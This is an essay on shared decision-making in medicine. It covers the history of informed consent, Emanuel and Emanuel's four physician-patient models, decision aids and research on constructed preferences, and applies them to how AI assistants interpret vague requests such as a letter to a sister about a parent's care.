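# Shared Decision-Making in Medicine as a Model for How AI Assistants Interpret Unclear Requests

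## Shared decision-making, decision aids and unclear requests to assistants

In shared decision-making, a clinician and a patient compare the reasonable options for the patient's care and choose based on the evidence and what matters to the patient. It differs from both the older arrangement, in which the doctor decided alone, and the idea that a doctor should simply carry out the patient's orders. Fowler (2011) names the Institute of Medicine, the National Quality Forum and the American Medical Association among the American organisations that have supported it.

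Patients often have to choose before they know what they want, sometimes between states of health they have never experienced. A similar difficulty arises when people make vague requests to an AI assistant (a conversational system, built on a large language model, that answers requests and carries out tasks). The person may not have decided what she is asking for, but the assistant still has to respond. Medicine has about four decades of debate and practice on how the better-informed party should act while the other is still deciding.

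### From consent to shared decisions

Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, trace the earliest mention of shared decision-making to the President's Commission's *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a report on informed consent that the US Congress had requested. To illustrate the older medical tradition, the report quotes a Hippocratic text that tells the physician to conceal most things from the patient, including his present condition and prospects. Charles, Whelan and Gafni (1999), in *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?*, still described paternalism as the approach that had dominated for many decades, though doctors, patients, ethicists and researchers had begun to challenge it.

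American courts had started to change this, but only narrowly. Under the old common law, a surgeon who operated without consent committed battery, and in 1914 a New York court declared that every adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to his own body. Neither rule required the patient to understand much. A California decision in 1957 introduced the phrase "informed consent" into the law and added a duty to disclose. Litigation then narrowed that duty, as the President's Commission explains. Courts saw only patients whom a treatment had injured, so they asked whether the doctor had warned of the risk that came true. They had little occasion to ask whether doctor and patient had discussed the choice, and a signed form could too easily replace that discussion.

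Physicians seem to have learned the doctrine in that form. When interviewers asked them what informed consent meant, 47% mentioned disclosing the risks of treatment. Only 14% mentioned alternative treatments, and 9% said it involved the patient making a choice or stating a preference.

The President's Commission wanted a broader account. It found the debate stuck between two caricatures, each of which put all the authority on one side. "Medical paternalism" gave the doctor the right and duty to decide in the patient's interest. "Patient sovereignty" gave the patient full control and made the doctor a technician who supplies facts and skills without trying to influence the decision. The report's alternative starts from what each person knows. The professional knows the diagnosis, the prognosis and the treatments, while the patient is better placed to judge how each treatment would affect her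 life, given her goals. They therefore need to talk, and the professional usually has to start the conversation.

Two values support this position, the patient's well-being and her self-determination. Self-determination matters partly because the patient usually knows best what would suit her. But the President's Commission argued that respect for her choice would matter even if "an expert (or a computer) could do the job better". A doctor who correctly guessed which treatment she would pick, and gave it without asking, would have served her well-being and still wronged her. She may let someone else decide, such as a trusted doctor, provided she knows that the decision is hers to hand over. If she defers because she thinks she is not entitled to decide, she has not exercised self-determination. She also cannot demand whatever treatment she likes, because her choice is among options that medicine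 accepts as having some chance of helping.

Practice fell short of this. In national surveys of 1,250 members of the public and 800 physicians for the President's Commission, 72% of the public said they would prefer to decide jointly with their doctors once they had heard the alternatives, yet 88% of the physicians believed that patients wanted the doctor to choose for them. Researchers who watched treatment on hospital wards found that staff hardly ever presented alternatives. This is weaker evidence than the surveys because the researchers mostly saw junior doctors handling routine care rather than senior surgeons discussing major operations.

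The Commission had supplied an ideal rather than a definition. Fifteen years later Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, complained that the concept was still "poorly and loosely defined" and set out four features that a decision must have to count as shared:

1. At least two people take part, the physician and the patient.
2. Both share information.
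3. Both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment.
4. They reach an agreement on the treatment to carry out.

The second feature rules out a consultation in which only the doctor gives information. The last two require more than an exchange of facts. A doctor who explains everything well and then leaves the patient to decide alone has informed her, but by Charles and colleagues' definition, the two have not shared the decision. *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999), a follow-up by the same researchers, separates the steps of a treatment decision and recognizes that a consultation may start in one style and move to another.

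They wrote their 1997 account with potentially life-threatening illness in mind, but the practice has since spread to much smaller choices. Piątkowska, Marszałek and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making*, note that asthma guidelines now recommend it for choosing an inhaler, where patients weigh factors such as price, environmental impact and portability.

### Preference-sensitive decisions and decision aids

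Some medical decisions leave little for the patient to weigh. The physicians in the 1982 survey thought the choice of antibiotic for strep throat was mainly theirs, and few patients would disagree. Other decisions are preference-sensitive, meaning they have more than one reasonable option and the best one depends on what the patient values.

The President's Commission used the example of a slipped disc, which still shows the structure well although back care has changed since. The patient can have surgery, or she can take medication and rest in bed, and the physician may not know which is better. If she became depressed during long periods in bed in the past, she may prefer surgery despite its greater risks. Another patient with the same disc problem who dreads surgery may choose medication and rest, and neither choice is a mistake.

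Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, consider shared decision-making especially suitable when the "best" option differs between people. They use "values" broadly, to cover feelings about a particular treatment as well as goals, worldviews and family or religious commitments. They also note that people can find it hard to work out what matters to them even when they have the evidence.

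Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites meant to help with both parts. They state a health decision, set out the options with their benefits and harms, and help the patient think about what matters to her. An aid for the slipped disc would say that there is a choice between surgery, medication with rest, and no further treatment, describe each option, and give its chances of relief and harm. It might then include a question about how she coped the last time she was stuck in bed.

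Decision aids come in many formats. Elwyn and colleagues describe short texts and diagrams for use during the consultation, and longer booklets, websites and videos that patients can go through later with family or friends. Some aids include an exercise, such as a scale for rating the importance of each outcome, while others only describe the options in enough detail for patients to imagine living with them. According to the IPDAS Collaboration's *International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS)* page, more than 500 aids exist or are in development, and the group publishes quality criteria because people have trouble telling which are reliable.

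The aim of shared decision-making is an informed preference, one that the person holds after she has understood the options and their consequences. The slipped-disc patient who wanted surgery at the start may still want it, but she now understands the alternatives.

### The three-step consultation

By 2012 the principles of shared decision-making were familiar, but clinicians lacked clear guidance on applying them in a busy clinic. Elwyn and colleagues proposed a three-step consultation.

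In the first, *choice talk*, the doctor makes sure the patient knows that reasonable options exist. The doctor tells the woman with the slipped disc that it has two sound treatments, which would affect her life differently. Some patients feel surprised or unsettled when a doctor offers them a say, and they may feel abandoned if they are left with the whole responsibility. Some decline the role at first.

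In *option talk*, the clinician finds out what the patient already knows and whether it is correct, then describes the alternatives in detail, including their harms and benefits, often using a decision aid. In *decision talk*, the last step, the clinician helps the patient consider what matters most and decide what is best, now or at a later visit.

In the model, a process called deliberation underlies the three steps. The patient weighs the options and imagines the futures they lead to. This begins as soon as she learns she has options, and much of it may happen at home, in conversation with other people. The steps should help her move from initial preferences to informed ones, so the model does not assume that she arrives with a finished answer that the doctor only has to draw out.

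Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, revised the earlier model after a year of consultation with 19 specialists, an online survey completed by 153 people from interested groups, and a further survey of 316 practising doctors. The biggest change was to replace the first step, "choice talk", with *team talk*. Users had found "choice talk" and "option talk" too easy to confuse, and critics thought the old model neglected patients' goals and their vulnerability when faced with a choice. In team talk, the clinician says that a choice exists, offers support in making it, and asks about the patient's goals, which then guide the comparison of options.

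One specialist objected that, with the new name, a draft of the model had lost "the essential point, often unrecognized, that there is a decision to be made", so the researchers added that task back. They also supplied a sample line for each step, such as "Tell me what matters most to you for this decision" for decision talk. The final diagram arranges the steps in a loop because real conversations return to earlier steps. Of the doctors who stated a preference, 57% preferred the loop to a straight line.

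This consultation measured whether professionals found the model clear and useful, and most did. Among the doctors, 67% called it easy to understand. The consultation did not test whether the model helps patients make better decisions, and only seven of the 153 people who completed the online survey identified themselves as patients.

*How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* is an observational study of hospital meetings where specialists discuss a cancer case with the patient present. It classified 78% of the relevant utterances as option talk, 17% as decision talk and 5% as team talk. The professionals mentioned that a decision was due but did not explicitly invite patients into the conversation, and they listed one option or sometimes two. Such meetings are an unusual setting, and an earlier appointment may have covered some of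 what was missing. In interviews for *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making in Oncology Consultations*, cancer clinicians recognised their own practice in the model but said that they did not separate option talk from decision talk. Separating these two later steps may matter less than including the first, team talk, which busy experts can skip without noticing.

### The letter to a sister

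A user types "help me write to my sister about Mum's care" to an AI assistant and adds nothing else. She has not decided whether to ask her sister for help, complain that her sister has done too little, or propose a care home. Her request is consistent with all three.

The assistant can write a fluent letter on any of the readings. One draft asks the sister to take over every other weekend. Another goes back over who did what in the past year. A third explains why their mother may no longer be safe at home and suggests that the two of them visit some care homes together. The user may well think the draft she gets is what she wanted to say, so she changes a few words and sends it. She might have felt the same about another draft and sent her sister a very different letter.

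Many unclear requests do not work like this. If the user knows that she wants to propose a care home and merely forgot to mention it, she will see that a letter full of complaints is wrong and say so. The harder case is a half-formed intention, where the person wants to do something but has not yet settled exactly what, so several readings of the request would fit. She then has much less to check the draft against, and whichever reading it follows may become what she meant.

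The letter resembles what clinicians call a preference-sensitive decision. She could reasonably write several different letters, and the best one depends on how much weight she gives to her own exhaustion, fairness between the sisters and their mother's safety. An assistant that returns one finished draft skips choice talk and presents a single option. But she asked for help with a letter, and she may not want a consultation.

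The issue between her and the assistant is interpretive authority, the power to settle what an unclear request or wish means. A doctor exercises some of it when she puts into words what a hesitant patient seems to want, a role that medical ethics assigns to the "interpretive" physician. An assistant exercises some whenever it picks one reading of a request and drafts from it, even if nobody intended it to have that authority.

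Clinicians in this position are expected to tell the patient that she has a choice, describe the options fairly, ask what matters to her, and let her pass the decision to someone else as long as she knows it is hers to make. Which of these norms, if any, should apply to an assistant asked to write a letter from a nine-word request?

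## Four models of who interprets the patient's wishes

How much a doctor should interpret a patient's wishes depends on how well the patient knows her own values. If she knows exactly what she values, she mainly needs facts, but if she is torn or confused, she needs some other kind of help, and doctors disagree about what it should be. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) sorts the possible answers into four models: paternalistic, informative, interpretive and deliberative. According to *New Dimensions in Patient–Physician Interaction*, this is the most widely studied classification of the clinical encounter. The models are ideal types, so a real consultation may match none of them exactly. All four leave room for the patient's autonomy but define it differently.

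### The breast cancer case

Emanuel and Emanuel illustrate the models with a 43-year-old woman who has found a lump in her breast. Surgery has revealed a 3.5 cm cancer, with no sign that it has spread. She recently divorced and has gone back to work as a legal aide to support herself. She must choose between a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, and a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and is usually followed by radiation. She must also decide whether to have chemotherapy, whose benefit for women like her was uncertain in 1992.

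A paternalistic doctor assumes that he and the patient share objective standards for what is best, so he has little need to ask what she wants. He tells her that lumpectomy with radiation is preferable and that he has already asked the radiation therapist to see her. He also recommends chemotherapy because he thinks the possible extra years are worth a few months of hardship. He selects the information that will encourage her to consent. Her autonomy consists of agreeing to his decision, now or later, when she is grateful for it.

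An informative doctor assumes that the patient knows her own values and lacks only facts. He tells her that about 80% of patients survive ten years after either a mastectomy or a lumpectomy with radiation, and that without radiation, the tumour has a 30% to 40% chance of returning in the breast after a lumpectomy. He adds that the studies of chemotherapy conflict and that she could join a trial. He makes no recommendation because it would compete with her control over the decision, which is how this model defines autonomy.

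An interpretive doctor assumes that the patient's values may be unclear, conflicting and only partly known to her. He gives her much the same facts, talks with her about her life, and then offers a reading of what she wants. In the script, he says that her wishes seem to conflict and offers "a perspective that fits your position". He suggests that fighting the cancer is important, but that it must leave her with a healthy self-image and time outside the hospital. He thinks this view favors radiation over months of chemotherapy with a doubtful benefit. He then asks "Do I understand you?" and offers to talk again in a few days. The patient still makes the decision, and she exercises her autonomy by coming to understand herself better. Emanuel and Emanuel compare this doctor to a cabinet minister advising a head of state.

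A deliberative doctor also explores the patient's values, but he treats them as open to revision and tells her which health-related values he thinks deserve more weight. He recommends radiation and suggests that she enter a chemotherapy trial, partly because trial patients receive excellent care and partly because she would be helping other women, as earlier volunteers helped her. He may try to persuade her but may not coerce her. In this model, autonomy means moral self-development, which includes examining her values and perhaps changing them.

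The choice of model affects the treatment as well as the tone of the conversation. Given the same evidence, the paternalistic doctor recommends chemotherapy, the interpretive doctor concludes that the patient would rather avoid it, and the deliberative doctor proposes a clinical trial.

Emanuel and Emanuel also mention and reject a fifth model, the instrumental one, in which the doctor pursues a goal unrelated to the patient, as in the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. *A Comprehensive Review of Acute Type A Aortic Dissection* uses this model to warn about medical AI that serves efficiency and cost-saving instead of the patient.

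### Which patients each model suits

Emanuel and Emanuel think the informative model rests on a false picture of people, though it appeals to anyone worried about doctors' power. Patients are often unsure what they want. They also have wishes about their own wishes, which philosophers call second-order desires. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. A doctor who supplies facts and waits for instructions doesn't help patients with either the uncertainty or the conflict.

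"Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship" treats the deliberative model as the standard and says doctors need a special justification to use another. An emergency justifies paternalism because a delay could cause irreversible harm. The informative model may suit a walk-in centre, where doctor and patient meet once and have no time to explore the patient's values. The example for the interpretive model is a 65-year-old woman with leukaemia who had decided against more chemotherapy if she relapsed, but is torn about whether to have it when she relapses a few months before the birth of her first grandchild.

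That last patient is easier to interpret than many because she can say what she wants without help. She wants to avoid the treatment and to meet her grandchild, but she has trouble deciding which matters more. A doctor has much less to work from when a patient has not yet formed her wishes.

The deliberative model also has problems. Doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against the other things people value, and a patient's care should not depend on the personal values of whichever doctor she sees. She may also have come for treatment rather than moral discussion. Emanuel and Emanuel reply that a doctor, like a good teacher, can persuade without imposing, and that patients already choose doctors partly for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who does few routine tests. The interpretive model matters most for unclear wishes, because the doctor tells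 the patient what she seems to mean, as an assistant does with a user.

### When the doctor's values pass for the patient's

Emanuel and Emanuel raise a serious objection to the interpretive model. Doctors have little time and often little skill in interpretation, so they may impose their own values while believing they are describing the patient's. The patient, who is ill and unsure of her views, may accept the description too readily. In practice, the interpretive doctor then becomes a paternalistic one. He may also be harder to resist than an openly paternalistic doctor, because a patient can recognise "I think you should" as an opinion but hears "it sounds as if you want" as a fact about herself.

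Their own script shows how this could happen. The case notes mention a divorce and a job but not how the woman feels about her appearance, yet the doctor speaks of her self-image and of avoiding disfigurement. She may have raised these concerns before his summary, and the researchers concede that the scripts may seem contrived. Still, real doctors seem to make the same assumption too often. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, cite research in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, when 7% of patients did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, while 59% of patients said they did.

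*When informed all women do not prefer breast conservation* (2009) reports that 35% of patients in a fairly well-educated and mostly white group preferred mastectomy once they fully understood the alternatives. This is compatible with the 7% figure, since a woman can choose to keep her breast without ranking it among her top priorities. Both findings are evidence against a doctor's assumption that any woman of 43 will want to avoid losing a breast.

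One reply is that the patient can correct him. The interpretive doctor asks whether he has understood, and she has several days to think. This protects the woman with leukaemia, who would notice at once if her doctor left out the grandchild. It does less for a patient with no settled view who, like the user with her draft letter, has little to check the summary against. (Whether she had any preference beforehand for the doctor to get wrong is a further question.)

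Mulley and colleagues offer a more practical reply, which is that doctors should diagnose a patient's preferences. They define a "preference diagnosis" as an inference about what the patient would choose if she were fully informed. The doctor sets aside what he would do in her place, starts from data on what similar patients care about, and refines his guess in conversation as she reacts to each option. If he is still unsure, he says that he is not ready to recommend anything. This would correct the 71% error, because the doctor would start from the true figure. But they admit that such data were "sparse to non-existent". Even good data could lead a doctor to replace an unusual patient's values with those of the majority, and the researchers warn against assuming that anyone is average.

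A doctor who misjudges what a patient wants would not easily learn of the mistake. Mulley and colleagues describe Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure who accepts her doctor's advice to have a mastectomy. She later learns that a friend chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first, and realises that she would have preferred that. Nobody investigates, because the cancer was real and the operation went well. A laboratory mix-up that led to the same operation would have brought an inquiry and perhaps a lawsuit.

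The doctor can also leave less to interpretation. *When informed all women do not prefer breast conservation* recommends asking how interested the woman is in keeping her breast and how important peace of mind and avoiding radiation are to her. She may be able to answer these questions without an overall view of her treatment, and the doctor's summary then has to fit her answers. He still has some influence because he chooses the questions, but she can check his interpretation against what she said. This seems the best of the replies, although none of them fully protects a patient who would agree to almost any plausible account of herself.

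### Where shared decision-making fits

Emanuel and Emanuel considered the versions of shared decision-making they examined to be the informative model under another name. In these versions, including that of the President's Commission, the doctor supplied facts and the patient supplied values. They quote one physician's view that what matters is "what Mrs. Smith thinks" and that ideally her doctors are not in the picture at all.

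Later writers place shared decision-making elsewhere. *Asking the right questions*, a paper on kidney disease in older patients, notes that people often see it as the middle ground between paternalism and leaving an informed patient to decide alone. *A Qualitative Comparative Study of the Doctor-Patient Relationship Model and Decision-Making Style* distinguishes a narrow version, equivalent to the interpretive model, from a broad one that includes the deliberative model. Some theorists discussed in *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* see it as a hybrid of the interpretive and deliberative models in which the patient has the final say.

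These writers disagree partly because "shared decision-making" covers several practices. The 1992 criticism is fair when the doctor supplies only facts and the patient supplies only values. It applies less well to the three-talk model of Elwyn and colleagues, because helping a patient move from an initial preference to an informed one is interpretive work. A clinician who then makes a recommendation comes closer to the deliberative model.

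Shared decision-making also adds to the four models. Charles and colleagues required both parties to agree on the treatment, whereas an informative doctor carries out whatever the patient selects. The three-talk model starts with team talk, in which the doctor invites the patient into the decision. He can do this before he knows whether her values are fixed, unclear or open to change, while Emanuel and Emanuel describe a doctor who has already formed a view on that. Their interpretive doctor gives the facts before his summary, but their account has no separate step for inviting her into the decision. A patient who has been invited is better able to treat the summary as a proposal.

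### Four replies to the letter request

An assistant could answer "help me write to my sister about Mum's care" in the manner of any of the four doctors.

| Model | Assumption about the user | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | One letter is best for her, and the assistant can identify it. | A finished letter asking the sister to take alternate weekends, with the advice to send it because it will cause the least conflict. |
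| Informative | She knows what she wants to say and needs information or drafting skill. | A list of possible letters (a request for help, a complaint, a care-home proposal), the likely effect of each, and an offer to write whichever she picks. |
| Interpretive | She has several wishes that she has not sorted out. | A few questions about the past months, then: "You seem to want rest more than an apology. Is that right?" A draft follows if she agrees. |
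| Deliberative | Her wishes could change if she thought them through. | The same questions, then an argument that their mother's safety should come before fairness between the sisters, and a suggestion to write about a care home. |

The common reply, a finished draft with no comment, is harder to classify. Its effect is close to paternalism because the assistant has chosen the content for her, even though nobody decided that they knew what was best for her. Yet it also looks like the informative model, since the assistant is carrying out an instruction.

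The interpretive reply requires information that the assistant may not have. A doctor who follows the interpretive model most fully tries to see the patient's life as a whole story, while the assistant starts with only nine words from the user. It would be guessing if it immediately told her that she sounded exhausted. By the Emanuels' reasoning about walk-in centres, the informative reply is the safer way to begin with a stranger. But it shares the weakness they found in the informative model generally, since a list helps only a user who can choose from it. If she cannot, the assistant has a reason to start asking about her situation.

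In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated twelve conversations in which people acting out medical scenarios asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for advice. The assistants generally recommended rather than commanded and left people room to decide, but they seldom asked targeted questions or drew the person into the decision. This puts them nearest to the informative style. In one of the better conversations, the assistant asked someone with stomach pain about food and stress before suggesting a cause, but it never checked whether the person agreed with the explanation. The study is weak evidence of how a current assistant would handle the letter, because the sample is very small, all three models are now old, and people asking about symptoms want different help from someone writing to her sister.

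### GPT-4 in the role of each doctor

In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could produce all four styles on request. For each style, they gave GPT-4 the breast cancer case and the Emanuels' description of that style, and told it to write a conversation between a patient and a doctor of that type. They then checked the dialogues against the same descriptions and concluded that GPT-4 could imitate all four.

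The dialogues differ as expected. The paternalistic doctor presses for prompt surgery, the informative one goes through risks and benefits, and the interpretive one begins by asking what matters most in the patient's life. But this is a proof of concept on a single case with an older model, and no real patient took part, as Zohny and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 wrote the patient's lines as well as the doctor's. Its patient answers the question about her life immediately and clearly, mentioning her work and some children who do not appear in the original case. A patient like that makes the interpretive doctor's job easy, so the exercise does not show how GPT-4 would cope with someone who replied that she did not know.

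The interpretive dialogue also contains a small example of the problem that worried the Emanuels. The doctor describes chemotherapy as more aggressive and likely to disrupt the patient's daily life, then asks how she feels about it, and she says she is worried. A little later the doctor lists avoiding chemotherapy among her preferences, and she agrees that this "sums it up well". The summary may be accurate, but the doctor had supplied much of her reason for wanting to avoid chemotherapy.

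GPT-4's paternalistic dialogue also differs from the 1992 original in the treatment it recommends. The 1992 doctor favoured lumpectomy with radiation, whereas GPT-4's doctor tells the same woman to have a mastectomy. Even when a patient asks a doctor to take charge, then, a great deal still depends on which doctor, or which output, she gets.

### Who chooses the style of help

In ordinary practice, a patient's style of care seems to depend heavily on her doctor's preference. *Clinical decision-making*, a large national survey of American physicians, found that three-quarters preferred to share decisions with patients. The role physicians preferred was the strongest predictor of the role they thought they played, and the two matched for 87% of them. These are the physicians' own perceptions, which may be too favorable.

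Zohny and colleagues would rather let patients choose the style, and they see language models as a way to do this. A doctor may lack the time or skill to switch between styles, but a patient could try several with a chatbot in one evening. They argue that respect for patients' autonomy is itself a reason to give them the choice. They also see a risk that patients will pick the style that suits their existing habits. Someone who likes to decide alone may choose the informative style and keep a false belief that a human doctor would have noticed, while someone who defers to experts may choose a style that lets her keep deferring. Patients now get whichever style their doctor happens to use, which at least exposes them to different approaches, though the researchers think this is unfair, especially to patients who already struggle to follow their doctors.

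A patient who hasn't formed her wishes may not know which style she wants either. Zohny and colleagues acknowledge this, and have built a chatbot, the "Medical Communication Style Instructor", which explains the trade-offs and helps a patient choose. But the same problem remains, because the chatbot also has to use some style to help her. If it only lists the four styles, it is using the informative style with someone who may be unable to choose from a list, and if it suggests which one would suit her, it is using the interpretive style.

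Trying the styles out could help, but people may come to prefer whichever one they happened to get. *How parents derive their informed role preferences for end-of-life medical decision-making* (Kuehlmeyer, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 articles reporting interviews with parents who had faced end-of-life decisions for an unborn or newborn child. Some parents had listened while doctors decided, and others had made the decision themselves. Most said they would accept the same role again, whichever it had been. One parent recalled that it was awful not to be asked, but later leaned towards thinking it was best. Kuehlmeyer and colleagues explain this partly by how people reduce the discomfort of a bad experience and find meaning in it.

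Grieving for a child is very different from wanting help with an email, and some parents gave their interviews years afterwards. Dissatisfied parents may also have been less willing to talk to researchers from the hospital concerned. Still, the finding weakens the case for settling the matter by asking the person, since her answer beforehand may be a guess and her answer afterwards may only show that she has got used to what happened. Users' satisfaction would therefore be poor evidence that an assistant had picked the right style for them.

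Kuehlmeyer and colleagues suggest that the doctor choose a style to fit the situation and announce it at the start, so that the parents can accept it or ask for a different one. A doctor who intends to recommend a course of action would say so and ask whether the family agrees with the reasoning. A doctor who wants to deliberate with them would say that the decision is still open. Responding to one proposed style is easier for an uncertain person than choosing among several. For the letter, the assistant could write: "I've drafted this as a request for help with the weekends. If you're not sure yet what you want to ask for, we can work that out first."

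## What it means for a preference to be unformed

A doctor can misread a patient's wishes only if the patient has some. A patient who says "I don't know" when offered a choice of treatments may be in one of several states of mind, and so may a user who sends an assistant a vague request. At least four are worth separating, because help that suits one can do harm in another.

A woman with operable lung cancer may have to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery gives her a better chance of being alive in five years, but a higher risk of dying within weeks.

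A patient may have a preference but be unable to express it. Perhaps she has discussed her treatment with her husband and wants radiation, but a stroke has damaged her speech.

A patient may lack the facts she needs to apply her values. For example, she may want to live as long as possible and ask for radiation because she mistakenly believes that most patients die during surgery.

A patient's values may conflict, or be too general to decide between treatments. For example, a patient may say that family comes first. This favours radiation if she is thinking of her daughter's wedding next month, and surgery if she is thinking of seeing her grandchildren grow up.

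Or she may have no preference until she chooses. She understands the figures and has thought about her family, but she has no view on how much risk she would accept this month for a better chance in five years. Either choice would make sense for her, and choosing will settle what she prefers.

A patient can be in more than one of these states at once. Most people would accept that patients can be misinformed, torn, or unable to put what they want into words. The claim that someone has no preference at all until she chooses is stronger, and it rests largely on psychology experiments.

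### Answers that depend on the question

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) concludes that people often construct their preferences while someone is asking for them. He reviews more than two decades of experiments in which how researchers asked people for their preferences made a large difference to the answers. Economists have traditionally assumed that a person ranks all her options and picks the highest, in which case it should make no difference how anyone asks her.

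Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of these experiments on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers pairs of bets, such as these:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24;
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. The gamblers first chose between them, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot, so which bet they preferred depended on how they were asked.

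People probably reverse their preferences because naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds. When researchers replaced the cash with prizes such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. This explanation doesn't show which answer was the true one, and Slovic and his colleagues were careful not to assume that the choice was right and the price was wrong.

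The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit these results. They listed thirteen possible objections, designed experiments to address them, and still found reversals. Later experiments eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results, and lost a lot of money when their choices were inconsistent. So people can learn to have consistent preferences about bets. But a patient choosing a cancer treatment usually has one try and never finds out how the other treatment would have gone.

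The effect also appears outside gambling. In another experiment Slovic describes, people compared cleaner air with a better computer, and 41% chose the air but put a higher cash value on the computer. Choosing seems to call for reasons, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. Slovic expects people to construct preferences mainly when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgical treatments. He does not claim that people construct all their preferences on the spot.

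Questions can do damage when a person has no firm view. *Knowing What You Want*, which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein first published in 1980, distinguishes three kinds of damage: questions can confuse her, hint at the correct answer, or make her opinion look clearer and more coherent than it is. An assistant is especially likely to cause the last kind. The user who asked for a letter to her sister felt vaguely uneasy about their mother's care, and a fluent draft presents that unease as a position.

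### The lung cancer experiment

The best-known medical evidence comes from McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 outpatients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people saw the results as chances of living and others saw them as chances of dying. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, reprint the figures:

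| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

The survival and mortality columns contain the same information, yet 18% of the 247 people who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. The difference in wording affected experienced physicians as much as patients. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero feels like a bigger gain than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%.

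McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery became more attractive when they named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at each stage. These shifts are weaker evidence of constructed preferences, since people learn something extra from a name or a life expectancy. The survival and mortality figures seem a cleaner test.

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected that many people had misread the mortality figures. The 32 deaths by one year include the 10 during treatment, and the 66 deaths by five years include those 32. A reader who takes each number as a new group of deaths gets 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients. They first repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan. With survival figures, 81% chose surgery, and with mortality figures only 20% did, a much larger gap than in the original. Several students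 complained that the totals came to more than 100.

They then gave 180 other students either the old wording or a clearer one, in which 10 patients die during surgery, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. The gap remained with the old wording, but with the clearer one, 73% of those who read survival figures and 71% of those who read mortality figures chose surgery. In a third study, an online survey of 430 people who saw only mortality figures, 52% of those given the old wording thought the numbers were wrong. Among those who chose radiation after reading the old wording, 45% cited a long-term benefit that it does not have.

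These readers lacked a fact and misunderstood the wording, which is why their choices shifted with it, so the experiment is weaker evidence for constructed preferences than its fame suggests. This explanation isn't settled, since Macchi and Zulato admit that people may have invented their reasons afterwards, and a smaller study they cite did find a framing effect with separate figures for each period. None of these studies asked people who were really choosing a treatment for lung cancer. Slovic's experiments with bets and prices are better evidence for constructed preferences in general, though they are further from medicine. A doctor should check that a patient has understood before concluding that she has no preference.

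### From initial to informed preferences

The three-step consultation is supposed to turn a patient's initial preference into an informed one. One of the two tasks Elwyn and colleagues give the clinician is to keep the patient from deciding in what the physician Al Mulley called "avoidable ignorance". A patient who doesn't know what the treatments do cannot work out what matters to her about them.

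The clinician's other task is to support the patient while she thinks. Patients often want to work out their views with a clinician they trust, and they think harder once they understand the options.

Informed preferences often differ from initial ones. Elwyn and colleagues cite 86 randomised trials of decision aids, in which patients gained knowledge and confidence and, in many situations, chose more conservative treatment once informed. A patient who changes her choice may have learned that her first one did not serve values she already had. Or she may have formed a view about, say, living with a scar only because the aid made her think about it.

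Both accounts fit the three-step model, so a clinician could follow it without choosing between them. But Elwyn and colleagues also claim that informed decisions are "more consistent with personal preferences", which makes sense for a patient who had preferences and lacked facts. A patient who forms her preference during the process had no earlier preference for the decision to be consistent with.

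### What a misdiagnosis assumes

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn use the term "silent misdiagnosis" of preferences for cases in which a doctor is wrong about what the patient would choose if she were fully informed. The word "misdiagnosis" implies that the preference already exists, as a tumour does before anyone looks for it, and that a doctor who misses it has made a mistake even if nobody ever finds out. Slovic quotes Tversky and Thaler's summary of three views about values. The first, which fits the idea of diagnosis, is that values are like body temperature, which exists whether or not the person reports it accurately. The second is that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third is that people commonly construct their values when someone asks about them.

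The definition Mulley and his colleagues give doesn't require the patient to have the preference in mind already. Susan, their patient who came to regret her mastectomy, had no wish for hormone therapy when she agreed to surgery, because she did not know about it. Her doctor missed what she would have chosen if she had known, and her reaction when she heard of her friend's treatment is good evidence of what that would have been.

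But a patient has a single informed preference only if every fair way of informing her would lead to the same choice. Suppose one honest and clear explanation would lead the woman with lung cancer to choose surgery, and another, just as honest and clear, would lead her to choose radiation. Then she has no single informed preference for her doctor to misdiagnose. He can still wrong her, for instance by picking the explanation that leads to the treatment he favours.

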